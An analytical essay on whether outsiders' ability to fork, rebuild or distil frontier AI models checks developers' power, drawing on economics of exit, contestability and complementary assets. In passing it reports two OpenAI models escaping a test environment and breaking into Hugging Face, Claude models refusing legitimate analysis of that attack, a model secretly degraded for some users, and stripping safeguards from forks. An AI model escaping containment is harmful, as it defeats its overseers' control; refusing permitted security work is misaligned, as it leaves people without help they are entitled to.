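# Does the ability to rebuild frontier AI systems keep their developers in check?

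## What it means to fork, rebuild or imitate a frontier AI system

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Their strongest models are closed, which means the company runs them on its computers and customers use them over the internet without ever getting a copy. The developer therefore controls the price, who may use the model, and how it behaves. Some people who worry about that power think it is kept in check by outsiders' ability to build a model that does the same job.

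A replica is any system outside the developer's control that can take the place of the developer's own. Outsiders can fork a model by taking released code or weights and developing them separately, rebuild one by training a comparable model from scratch, or distil one by training a new model on its outputs. People disagree about whether replicas restrain developers, leave power where it was, or mostly give dangerous abilities to more people. Much of that disagreement depends on what an outsider gets from each route.

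### How developers make a frontier model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run and modify the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a frontier AI system. They first collect text, code and images, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the model is trained on billions or trillions of examples and acquires general knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). They then add filters, web search and a chat interface, make the system available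 to users, and keep adjusting it as problems turn up.

One example is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pre-trained the largest, which has 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then on about 1.9 trillion more that it had chosen more carefully. It then trained five specialist versions, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged their weights into one model, which takes a few minutes. Finally, it fine-tuned the model to address gaps found in testing. Someone who downloads only the finished weights gets the resulting model without a record of these decisions.

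Outsiders can rent chips, hire engineers who change jobs, and use raw text, much of which is public. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, point to Common Crawl, an open collection of about 4.5 billion web pages. The developer's filtered data, its training code and what it has learned from its users are harder to get. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how companies build the most advanced models, and least about the ones that companies run only internally.

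### Forking released weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, though usually not its training data or full training code. A leading example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3, 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3.

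To fork such a model, an outsider needs to download it and have enough hardware to run it. For a production service, the cloud vendor Northflank relays Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The outsider can then tune the model for a language or a trade, remove its safeguards, and run it where the original developer can't monitor it. The developer can't take the model back either, because nobody can recall every copy of a published file. A customer who fears losing access may care about this most.

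The developer keeps the training data, the recipe and the next version. Slater and Masiello argued that a programmer who forks ordinary software can rewrite any line of it, whereas everyone who built on Meta's LLaMA model remained bound by choices Meta had made in pre-training. "Bound" may be a little strong, because later tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But a fork starts with its parent's knowledge and flaws, and when the parent's developer fixes a flaw, the copies still have it unless their owners install the fix.

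Forking also depends on a developer releasing its model's weights. OpenAI released the weights of two models in August 2025, its first since 2019, but provided GPT-5 only as a service. An outsider could fork GPT-5 or Claude only after a leak or a theft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. So a fork that might restrain a closed developer is usually a fork of another company's model. Building on another company's model is already ordinary business practice. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

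### Open-weight and fully open models

People often use "open" to mean quite different things. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, so that others can repeat the training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a slightly looser standard for AI. Its Open Source AI Definition requires the weights, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". A developer may describe data that it can't lawfully share, such as medical records, instead of publishing it.

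Hardly any well-known release meets the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the definition requires. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives an example of an in-between case, Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data but not all of it.

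Fully open models exist. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the models at successive points in training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar release for a smaller family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. A public consortium in Switzerland has also released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

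Open weights may be enough for a customer who only wants to leave one supplier, but the training data matter to anyone who needs to know why a model behaves as it does. Ettinger and colleagues write that researchers can trace Olmo 3's chains of reasoning back to the original training data. Researchers can also remove part of the data and retrain the model, which they could not do with the finished weights alone.

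### Rebuilding from scratch

Rebuilding a frontier AI system means training a new model from scratch, without using anyone else's weights. This takes data, a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, people who have done it before, and money, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Published work can shorten the process. For example, the K2 Team took the basic dimensions of three of its smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3, and the design of its two largest sparse models (which use only part of their weights for each token) from a paper by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

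Even a complete recipe won't yield an identical model. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* concedes that training runs are hard to repeat reliably, even for a system's creators. That hardly matters here, because customers need a model that does the same work, not one with the same weights.

The original developer keeps its weights, its unpublished methods, its customers and whatever it runs internally. But it has no control over the new model, because the rebuilder doesn't need an account with the developer or access to its next version. A rebuild is therefore the most independent kind of replica, though also the hardest to bring up to the frontier. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, the largest *K2-Horizon* model scored 65.3 and beat the four open-weight models its team chose for comparison. On the same test, Moonshot AI lists 76.5 for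 Kimi K3 and 77.9 for Claude Fable 5, though the test setups may differ. The K2 Team names expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main weakness.

### Distilling from outputs

Distillation passes ability from a "teacher" model to a "student". The outsider sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using variations on this method. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, and used Claude to grade answers so that the grades could steer another model's training.

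Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones without controversy. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model without permission. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. By October 2026 the alleged total had grown to at least 44.8 million exchanges and four firms, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which takes its figures from Anthropic's allegations. Reuters (2026), in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. It adds that distillation is not illegal.

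An outsider who wants to distil needs access to the teacher model and a sufficiently capable student model, either its own or an open-weight one. In practice, developers therefore combine the routes. For example, a company can train a base model from scratch, improve it with a rival's outputs, and publish the weights for others to fork. The training set for distillation can be small, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples.

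The developer keeps the teacher's weights and controls access to the model. Distillation alone can't push past the best existing model, so anyone training a student has to keep returning to the teacher. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the launch. A developer can ban accounts, check identities, or alter the answers so that a student learns less from them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a way to do the last of these by altering the teacher's internal activity when a query looks malicious, which changes the style of the answer but leaves its content largely correct. Students trained on such answers learned less, and ordinary customers got the normal output. These measures don't undo what a student has already learned, but a developer that meant to misbehave could use them to shut outsiders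 out just when they most wanted to copy its model.

### What a replica might check

The most obvious abuse is to overcharge customers or cut them off. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. But it also publishes its weights under a permissive licence, so another company that can run the models for less is free to charge less. Customers of a closed model can't get the same model elsewhere and have to look for a different one. Cutting people off can be lawful and even well meant, but it still shows how much control a closed developer has over who uses its model. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell Claude in China, citing national security.

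A developer can also degrade or slant its model in ways users can notice, such as making it worse for some customers or having it avoid certain subjects. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

Hidden loyalties are harder to deal with. The developer trains the model to secretly serve a person or group, for instance by giving their opponents slightly worse advice. Users who don't notice have no reason to leave, and anyone who forks the model may inherit the loyalty.

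The most serious of the four abuses is seizing political power with a capability that nobody else has. A developer could do this with a model it had never sold or shown to anyone, so losing customers wouldn't stop it. A replica would help only if it gave other people a comparable capability in time.

Any of these can arise through capture, in which an owner, executive, faction or government uses a developer for its own ends. Founding a company with good intentions does not prevent this. Capture also matters when choosing a replica, because one made under the same government may give in to the same pressure.

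### What makes a replica credible

A replica need not exist yet to have an effect. It is credible if the developer expects that outsiders would in fact produce it and use it should the developer misbehave. Five conditions bear on that:

1. It has nearly the same capability, at least for the work in question. Kimi K3 comes close to this for command-line work and falls short on the hardest academic questions.
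2. Outsiders can afford it, and that includes the cost of running the model as well as of making it.
3. It arrives soon. Mozilla puts the lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months, which is short for a customer with a grievance and may be long in a political crisis.
4. It doesn't depend on the developer. A distilled model that needs fresh outputs does, and so does a fork whose owner is waiting for the next release.
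5. People are legally free to use it. Some open-weight licences, Kimi K3's among them, demand a separate agreement from large commercial hosts.

The same conditions make proliferation (the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors) easier, because a capable, cheap and quickly available replica that no developer controls is as useful to a criminal group as to a stranded customer. If its weights are open, users can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

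## The view that the ability to rebuild restrains developers

Supporters of this view think a developer behaves better when its customers could leave for a replica, even if few ever do. A company that raised its prices tenfold, or trained its model to avoid criticising some politician, would lose business to whoever offered the same ability without the abuse. If the company expects that, it has a reason not to try. Supporters don't have to assume that the developer means well, which is much of the argument's appeal to people who doubt that good intentions last when money and power are at stake.

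### The case its supporters make

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the development of the most capable models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, any more than they could make a computer that is useless for blackmail. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the weights from the public and allow access only through a filtered service. But people inside the company still have the whole model. They can tune it, study its internal activity, alter its weights, and use it to build the next model faster than anyone outside can.

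Howard thinks this gap would be dangerous in itself. People who want power would steal the weights, pay to train their own model, or work their way into senior posts at the companies and agencies that control one. He expects this last kind of takeover, known as capture, even at organisations that began with good intentions. Society would split into "haves" and "have-nots". He proposes giving everyone the full model, so that the many people who want to protect others can use whatever the attackers use.

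Howard wants people to have the model already, which goes further than relying on their ability to rebuild it. He also put the price of making one at about $100 million, which he thought any company in the Fortune Global 2000 could afford. That seems to weaken his own worry about monopoly, since two thousand companies could each have a model. Howard answers that the proposed rules would let those companies build a model for their own use but not give it to the public.

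Three years later, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) put the full cost of training a new frontier model much higher, in the billions. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only with the consent of a few companies. He thinks many of those companies' leaders are thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons as a "credible alternative", though he concedes that it would never match the largest developers' budgets.

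In his Harvard lecture, Lambert lists four reasons why people want open models: commercial interest, scientific progress, freedom and concern about concentration of power. He phrases that last concern as a question: "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" Lambert places himself among those who want openness for the sake of science, so he is describing a coalition more than defending this argument.

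The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that doesn't sell AI, argues that open research spreads the scarce expertise needed to build a language model, so more groups can build one and each model has less power. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds the risk that a few dominant closed providers would help write rules that keep newcomers out. Such rules would make rebuilding harder just as people had more reason to do it, which would weaken the check on developers.

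### The industry letter and who signed it

The best-known statement of the view is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The signers argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. They say open weights also let customers avoid being "locked into a single provider", keep control of their data, and run a model wherever they like, whereas relying on a few closed models leaves the country with single points of failure. The signers admit that open weights carry real risks. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

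Nvidia's copy of the letter carries the original 25 signatures. By 2 August the number had reached 235, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Many of the signers stand to make money from open models:

- Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them.
- Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI rent out computing power or host models for customers.
- Meta, Mistral and Reflection develop open-weight models, and Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing them.
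- Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise pay closed developers' prices.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation have less obvious commercial stakes. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, as Axios points out, because cheap open models could reduce its profits and OpenAI's as both prepare to sell shares to the public.

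Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, explains that Nvidia wants to avoid a world with a few giant customers, because such customers would design their own chips. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, makes the same point, with some exasperation at the signers' motives, but accepts that having many models may reduce the concentration of power.

Nvidia's selfish motive doesn't make the argument false, and in one respect it helps, because a rich company with its own reasons to fund alternatives may be more dependable than volunteers. But Nvidia wants many buyers for its chips, which is different from wanting honest models. Its support may also depend on who is in charge. Lambert called the November 2026 resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models.

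### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how unhappy customers affect an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers can learn from complaints what has gone wrong. When customers leave, the organisation loses revenue, and its managers know that something is wrong but may have to guess what.

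Easier exit does not always mean more discipline. Hirschman began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite stiff competition from lorries. He suspected that the competition was part of the reason. The shippers who cared most about good service had switched to the roads, so the railways lost their most persistent critics. The lost revenue put little pressure on the railways to improve because the state covered the deficit. Hirschman saw the same danger in state schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones. A monopoly that a few customers can leave may therefore perform worse than one that nobody can leave, because the customers who leave are the ones most likely to complain.

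Later researchers found some support for this. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a model in which customers are more likely to complain when few firms serve a market, and tested it on tweets to U.S. airlines. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, showed that in theory more competition could raise or lower the number of complaints. Their data on local telephone service gave considerable support to Hirschman's conjecture.

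AI customers differ in the same way as Nigerian shippers did. A bank can hire engineers to test a model for bias, and can rent chips to run an open-weight one. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals is unlikely to do either. If the banks leave, the developer keeps the customers who are least likely to notice a problem. But a bank can use an open model for some work and keep paying a closed developer for the rest, so it can still complain to the developer after finding an alternative. Its complaints may even have more influence, because the developer knows the bank could leave altogether.

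An episode in June 2026 shows how voice can work. Anthropic had designed Claude Fable 5 to give less effective help with building frontier language models, including training pipelines and chip design, without telling users. Many researchers objected. Within about two days of the launch, Willison recounts, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible, though it didn't remove them. The researchers' complaints may have carried more force because they could have moved to other models. But Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch (Goldman 2026), and it may have wanted to end an embarrassing story. The hidden limit is especially relevant to replicas because it affected the people trying to build them.

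### The threat of a new competitor

Hirschman's customers need another supplier to move to, but a separate economic theory explains how an alternative could matter before it exists. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, summarised work he had done with John Panzar and Robert Willig. They call a market perfectly contestable if entry is free and exit is costless. Entry is free if a newcomer has no disadvantage in its production methods or in how customers judge the quality of its product. Exit, which here means a competitor leaving the industry rather than a customer leaving a supplier, is costless if the competitor can recover whatever it spent on entering.

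Suppose a monopolist in such a market earns $10 million a year more than it needs to stay in business. A newcomer can copy the product, charge slightly less and take the customers. If the monopolist cuts its price, the newcomer sells its equipment for what it is worth and leaves with its profit. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The monopolist can prevent it only by charging no more than its costs require and avoiding waste. When two or more firms already sell the product, the threat of entry pushes the price down further, to the cost of supplying one more unit.

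Baumol called the potential entrants the "heroes" of this story and concluded that if nobody has entered an industry for years, the reason may be that the incumbent behaves well. So if nobody has closely replicated an AI developer's system, we can't tell from that alone whether the developer is under effective pressure or none. But Baumol described perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it.

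Training a frontier model is far from the benchmark. A company can resell or reuse its chips, but it can't recover what it spent on computing time and salaries for a model nobody wants. Stiglitz (1987) argued that spending on research and development in general is mostly sunk, meaning that a firm can't recover it by leaving the market. Some of the data, code and experience may be useful for the next model, so the loss isn't always total.

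Hit-and-run entry also works only if the newcomer can make its profit before the incumbent responds. A developer can change its prices or policies in a day, far faster than a rival can raise money, prepare data and train a model. Suppose a rival spends $500 million on a replica because customers are angry about some abuse. On the day the rival launches, the developer ends the abuse, most customers stay, and the rival loses most of its money. A rival that foresees this won't start, so a developer that knows this has little reason to fear entry.

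Sunk costs also weakened the threat of entry in laboratory experiments. Coursey, Isaac and colleagues (1984), in *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs*, ran experimental markets in which entry costs were neither zero nor prohibitive. The strong version of the theory did less well, and the markets developed in very different ways. The discipline became less reliable, though the results don't show that it disappeared.

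A rival can get around the problem in two ways. It can sign up customers on long contracts before it builds anything, so that it isn't ruined if the incumbent suddenly changes course. Or it can use weights that somebody else has already paid to train. A hosting company can download an open-weight model, rent chips and start selling access. If the closed developer reforms a month later, the host can return the chips or load a different model and lose very little. Hosting open-weight models is probably the closest thing to hit-and-run entry in AI.

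Hugging Face used released weights in much this way in July 2026, though as a customer rather than a competitor. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Claude models refused to do much of the analysis of the attack, because their safeguards didn't distinguish between studying an exploit and launching one. Hugging Face was able to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without raising money or waiting for anyone to train a model. It used a version compressed by Nvidia.

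Licences can also restrict which companies host a model. Kimi K3's requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement, and Lambert notes that Meta's Muse Spark Open has a similar condition. GLM-5.2 has no such condition. Somebody still has to train the original model, and hosts with no training costs can undercut its developer, which leaves the developer less money for the next model.

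### How much abuse would customers tolerate?

A simple model helps to show how much released weights change. The dollar amounts are invented, except where a source is named.

Suppose *N* users each lose *a* dollars a year because a developer abuses its position. The loss might be an excessive price, or the value of work that a degraded model does badly. A replica costs *F* dollars to make. Switching to it costs each user *s* dollars once, for things like rewriting software and retraining staff. The replica is somewhat worse than the original, which costs each user *g* dollars a year. Everyone plans over *T* years.

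If the users stay, they lose *NaT* dollars in total. If they build the replica and switch, they pay *F* + *Ns* + *NgT*. Building it is worthwhile for the group when staying costs more:

*NaT* > *F* + *Ns* + *NgT*

Dividing both sides by *NT* gives the amount of abuse per user per year above which building pays:

*a* > *g* + *s*/*T* + *F*/(*NT*)

The right-hand side can be called the tolerated abuse. A developer that knows the numbers can take almost that much from each user every year without giving that user a good reason to leave.

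In an example with a million users and a two-year horizon, switching costs each user $100 and the replica is worse by $50 a year. The switching cost and the worse replica each contribute $50 per user per year to the abuse users will tolerate. If the group has to train a model from scratch for $500 million, that adds $250, and the tolerated abuse is $350. If it can adapt released weights for $5 million, that adds only $2.50, and the tolerated abuse falls by about 70%, to $102.50.

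The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Case | Cost of replica | Users | Years | Annual quality loss | Tolerated abuse per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | $500 million | 1 million | 2 | $50 | $350 |
| Adapt released weights | $5 million | 1 million | 2 | $50 | $102.50 |
| Train at Howard's 2023 price | $100 million | 1 million | 2 | $50 | $150 |
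| Train for $2 billion, in line with Konwinski's "billions" | $2 billion | 1 million | 2 | $50 | $1,100 |
| Train for a small group | $500 million | 10,000 | 2 | $50 | $25,100 |
| Train a model that is useful for six months | $500 million | 1 million | 0.5 | $50 | $1,250 |
| Adapt released weights that are much worse | $5 million | 1 million | 2 | $300 | $352.50 |

Small groups have little leverage if they have to train a model themselves. Ten thousand speakers of a minority language would have to suffer enormous losses before a $500 million model was worth it to them. Short time horizons also weaken their position, and they are realistic because a good model can look dated within months. In the last row, the weights are almost free, but the developer can impose losses as large as it could when users had to rebuild the model, because the replica isn't good enough.

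Once released weights are available, making them even cheaper does little to restrain the developer further. In the main example, $100 of the remaining $102.50 comes from switching costs and lower quality. Making it easier for customers to move their data and software, or improving the open models, would restrain the developer more.

### What the result depends on

The formula assumes that users notice the abuse. If they can see only a tenth of the harm, a developer could impose $1,025 of harm a year on each of them before even using released weights seemed worthwhile. Overcharging is easy to see on a bill, but a slightly worse answer is much harder to detect. Researchers learned about the hidden limit in Fable 5 because Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page document published with the model. Willison linked to a post about it titled "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know".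 A developer that intended to deceive its customers would presumably not disclose such a limit.

It also assumes that users can act together. Splitting the cost of training a $500 million model among a million people would come to $500 each, and each of them would prefer to let the others pay. A company could put up the money and recover it through its prices, but it would then face the problem that the incumbent could reform on launch day. Howard suggested that volunteers might pool the graphics cards in their gaming computers, as people have done for scientific projects such as Folding@home. A very large customer or a government might also pay the full cost, which would remove the need for users to coordinate but give the replica a powerful owner of its own.

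This view is much stronger if capable weights are already public than if outsiders only know how to make them. With public weights, each user can weigh a developer's abuse against the trouble of switching and the loss of quality, and leave without waiting for anyone else. A company hosting the weights only has to attract enough customers to cover a small outlay.

Finally, the ability to rebuild restrains a developer only if the people harmed are its paying customers. A government that buys a model to track its critics may be satisfied with it, and the critics, who aren't customers, can't switch to a replica. Their losses don't count towards *a* in the formula, however large they are, so even a cheap and excellent replica would give the developer no reason to stop.

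## The view that replicas leave power where it was

A company can lose control of its model but keep most of what made the model profitable. It may still own the data centres, the customers' accounts and the browser through which people reach the model. People who take this view accept that outsiders can make good copies of models, but they think the copies do little harm to the largest technology companies, because anyone who runs one still needs things those companies own.

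### Openness on the large companies' terms

The best-known statement of this view is *Open (For Business)* by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023). They grant that openness can bring transparency (outsiders can inspect a system), reusability (they can use it for their own purposes) and extensibility (they can build on it). But openness doesn't give anyone the means to train a large model from scratch, or make one cheaper to run for millions of people. Even the most open non-commercial projects usually lease their computers from large technology companies. They therefore consider openness necessary for a level playing field but far from sufficient. In 2024 they published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. It examined models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and concluded that openness alone doesn't change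 the concentration of power.

Widder and colleagues also argue that large companies gain from openness. When a company publishes a model or a programming framework, outside developers write tools for it, fix its bugs and adapt it to new uses. The company can bring the best of this work into its own products for free. Other firms design their software around its formats, so its choices become the standard. They wrote the paper after noticing that many of the companies that open AI was supposed to threaten were calling the loudest for open-source AI to be exempt from regulation. The signatures of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia on the industry letter of July 2026 fit that pattern.

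Free work from outsiders can arrive very quickly. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its LLaMA model, the weights were leaked on the forum 4chan. Within a month, outsiders had made versions that followed instructions and compressed versions that needed less hardware. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, reports that by the end of the year, close to 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups built on LLaMA or its direct descendants. Still, Meta hadn't planned the leak, and its rivals could learn from the improvements as easily as Meta could.

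### Who profits when copying is easy

The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj start from a theory that David Teece published in 1986 to explain why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. Teece argued that profit depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who controls the complementary assets. These are whatever else it takes to turn the invention into something customers will pay for, such as factories, a sales network or a trusted brand. The inventor can profit if copying is hard, but if it is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to get.

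Azoulay and colleagues give synthetic insulin as an example. The patents on its formulation expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market because of their brands and distribution. The economists expect something similar in AI. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep competitors out for long, but they predict that a few large firms will control the complementary assets and confine newcomers to building applications.

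Suppose a hospital pays $10 million a year for an AI service, which is the most it would be willing to pay. Of this, $6 million goes to the developer for the model and $4 million to a cloud company for machines that cost $3 million to provide. Then a free model of equal quality appears. If many cloud companies compete, the hospital's bill falls towards $3 million. If only one has enough machines, it can charge nearly $10 million, so the hospital saves little and the cloud company gets nearly all the money that used to go to the developer.

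Free weights therefore help customers only if they also have a choice of suppliers for everything else they need.

### Chips

A fork needs much the same hardware as the model it replaces, so whoever runs it still depends on the chip makers. In November 2026 NVIDIA, the largest of them, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, up 110% from a year earlier.

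Someone who holds a model's weights can adapt them to run on chips other than Nvidia's. Google and Amazon design their own, AMD sells an alternative, and Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China. But Google and Amazon are also two of the three largest cloud companies, so a customer who avoids Nvidia may end up depending more on one of them.

Nvidia has power over a fork mostly through the price and supply of chips. A company that sells chips to a data centre doesn't normally see what people ask the model, and it would struggle to slant the answers.

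### Cloud computing

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, and most organisations rent theirs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s using rated speeds, which only approximate real performance, and its data don't cover every owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rented abroad.

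The best-known developers rent most of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If a replica took half of OpenAI's customers, it would probably run on machines that belong to the same few companies, which would lose some business from OpenAI and gain it from the replica's operator.

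How much this layer constrains a fork depends on how many people the fork has to serve. Many companies can rent out enough chips for one installation of Kimi K3, but replacing ChatGPT for the public would take far more. OpenAI had around a billion users in 2025 and used about half of its computing to serve them, so a million users needed very roughly 900 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a replica for 100 million people would need about 90,000. That is less than half a per cent of the world's stock, but somebody would have to be willing to rent out that many. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which left a lot for others, though Epoch warns that the five developers' share may grow.

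A fork does let its owner change cloud companies, and there are now more to choose from. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of spending on all cloud services in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*), down from 63% a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*). Some of the fastest growth is among "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

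Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, draws on commentary from Nvidia's chief financial officer to show how much neoclouds rely on Nvidia's money as well as its chips. Nvidia has $32 billion of lease agreements directly with neoclouds, and has said it will be selective about which ones it supports. A customer who leaves Amazon for a neocloud may therefore become more exposed to Nvidia.

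### Data from existing users

When people correct a chatbot, flag a bad answer or rephrase a question, the developer learns where its model fails. It can train on this feedback, and the better model may attract more users, who supply more feedback. Azoulay and colleagues call this a data network effect. The owner of a fork gets none of the feedback that reaches the original developer after the weights are released, and so has to attract other users.

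It isn't clear how large the advantage is. The three economists thought it too early to say that human feedback would favour the biggest services. If the advantage were decisive, a company with a billion users should be pulling away, but Mozilla estimates that open models are only months behind. Distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small, since it gives a company some of the benefit of a rival's feedback without having its users.

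### Phones, browsers and office software

Many people use whichever assistant comes with their phone, browser or word processor. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the owner of a browser such as Google's Chrome or Microsoft's Edge can make its own model the default, as browser owners already do with search engines. The owner can also use a person's location and browsing history to improve the model's answers. A free model of equal quality has neither advantage, and most people who never change a default will never try it, so a fork does almost nothing to help them get around this layer.

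Companies that choose their own software are in a better position. A programmer can switch a coding tool to a different model in minutes if the tool allows it. But the tool's supplier decides whether it does, so even a capable customer can find that a good fork won't work with the software its staff use all day.

Together, the layers suggest that a replica threatens some developers much more than others. Google designs its own chips and has a large cloud business, a leading browser and a phone operating system. If somebody released a perfect copy of its Gemini model, Google would still have all of these and could earn money by hosting the copy. Anthropic depends much more on selling access to its models, so a perfect copy of Claude would hurt it badly. Replicas might therefore restrain independent developers while strengthening the large companies that rent them computing power.

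### A hospital with its own copy

A hospital that uses a closed model to summarise patients' records and draft discharge letters might worry that the developer will change the model or raise the price. It could instead download an open-weight model, tune it on its own past letters, and run it on chips rented from Amazon.

The hospital no longer depends on the closed developer. Neither that company nor the maker of the open-weight model can retire the version the hospital has tested, close its account or see its prompts.

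The hospital still depends on Amazon, which can raise its prices, run short of servers or decline to renew the contract. Amazon in turn needs chips. The company that sells the hospital its patient-record software can still decide which models may connect to it. The hospital also has to wait for somebody else to train a better model, and it needs staff to test and secure the one it has, work that used to be largely the developer's job.

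How much control the hospital gains depends on how it rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the large clouds also offer open-weight models as a ready-made service. Using one takes much less work, but the cloud company then runs the model and can decide when to update or withdraw it. The hospital would have swapped one supplier for another, and if it had moved from Gemini to an open model on Google's cloud, its supplier would still be Google.

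### Why control of one layer may still matter

One reply is that the hospital is still better off than before, despite its remaining dependences, because it can take its model elsewhere if Amazon treats it badly. At half a byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills 1.4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 20 minutes. Moving the patient records and agreeing new contracts would take far longer. But the model should behave much the same on the new machines, whereas a customer who leaves a closed model has to switch to a different one and retest everything.

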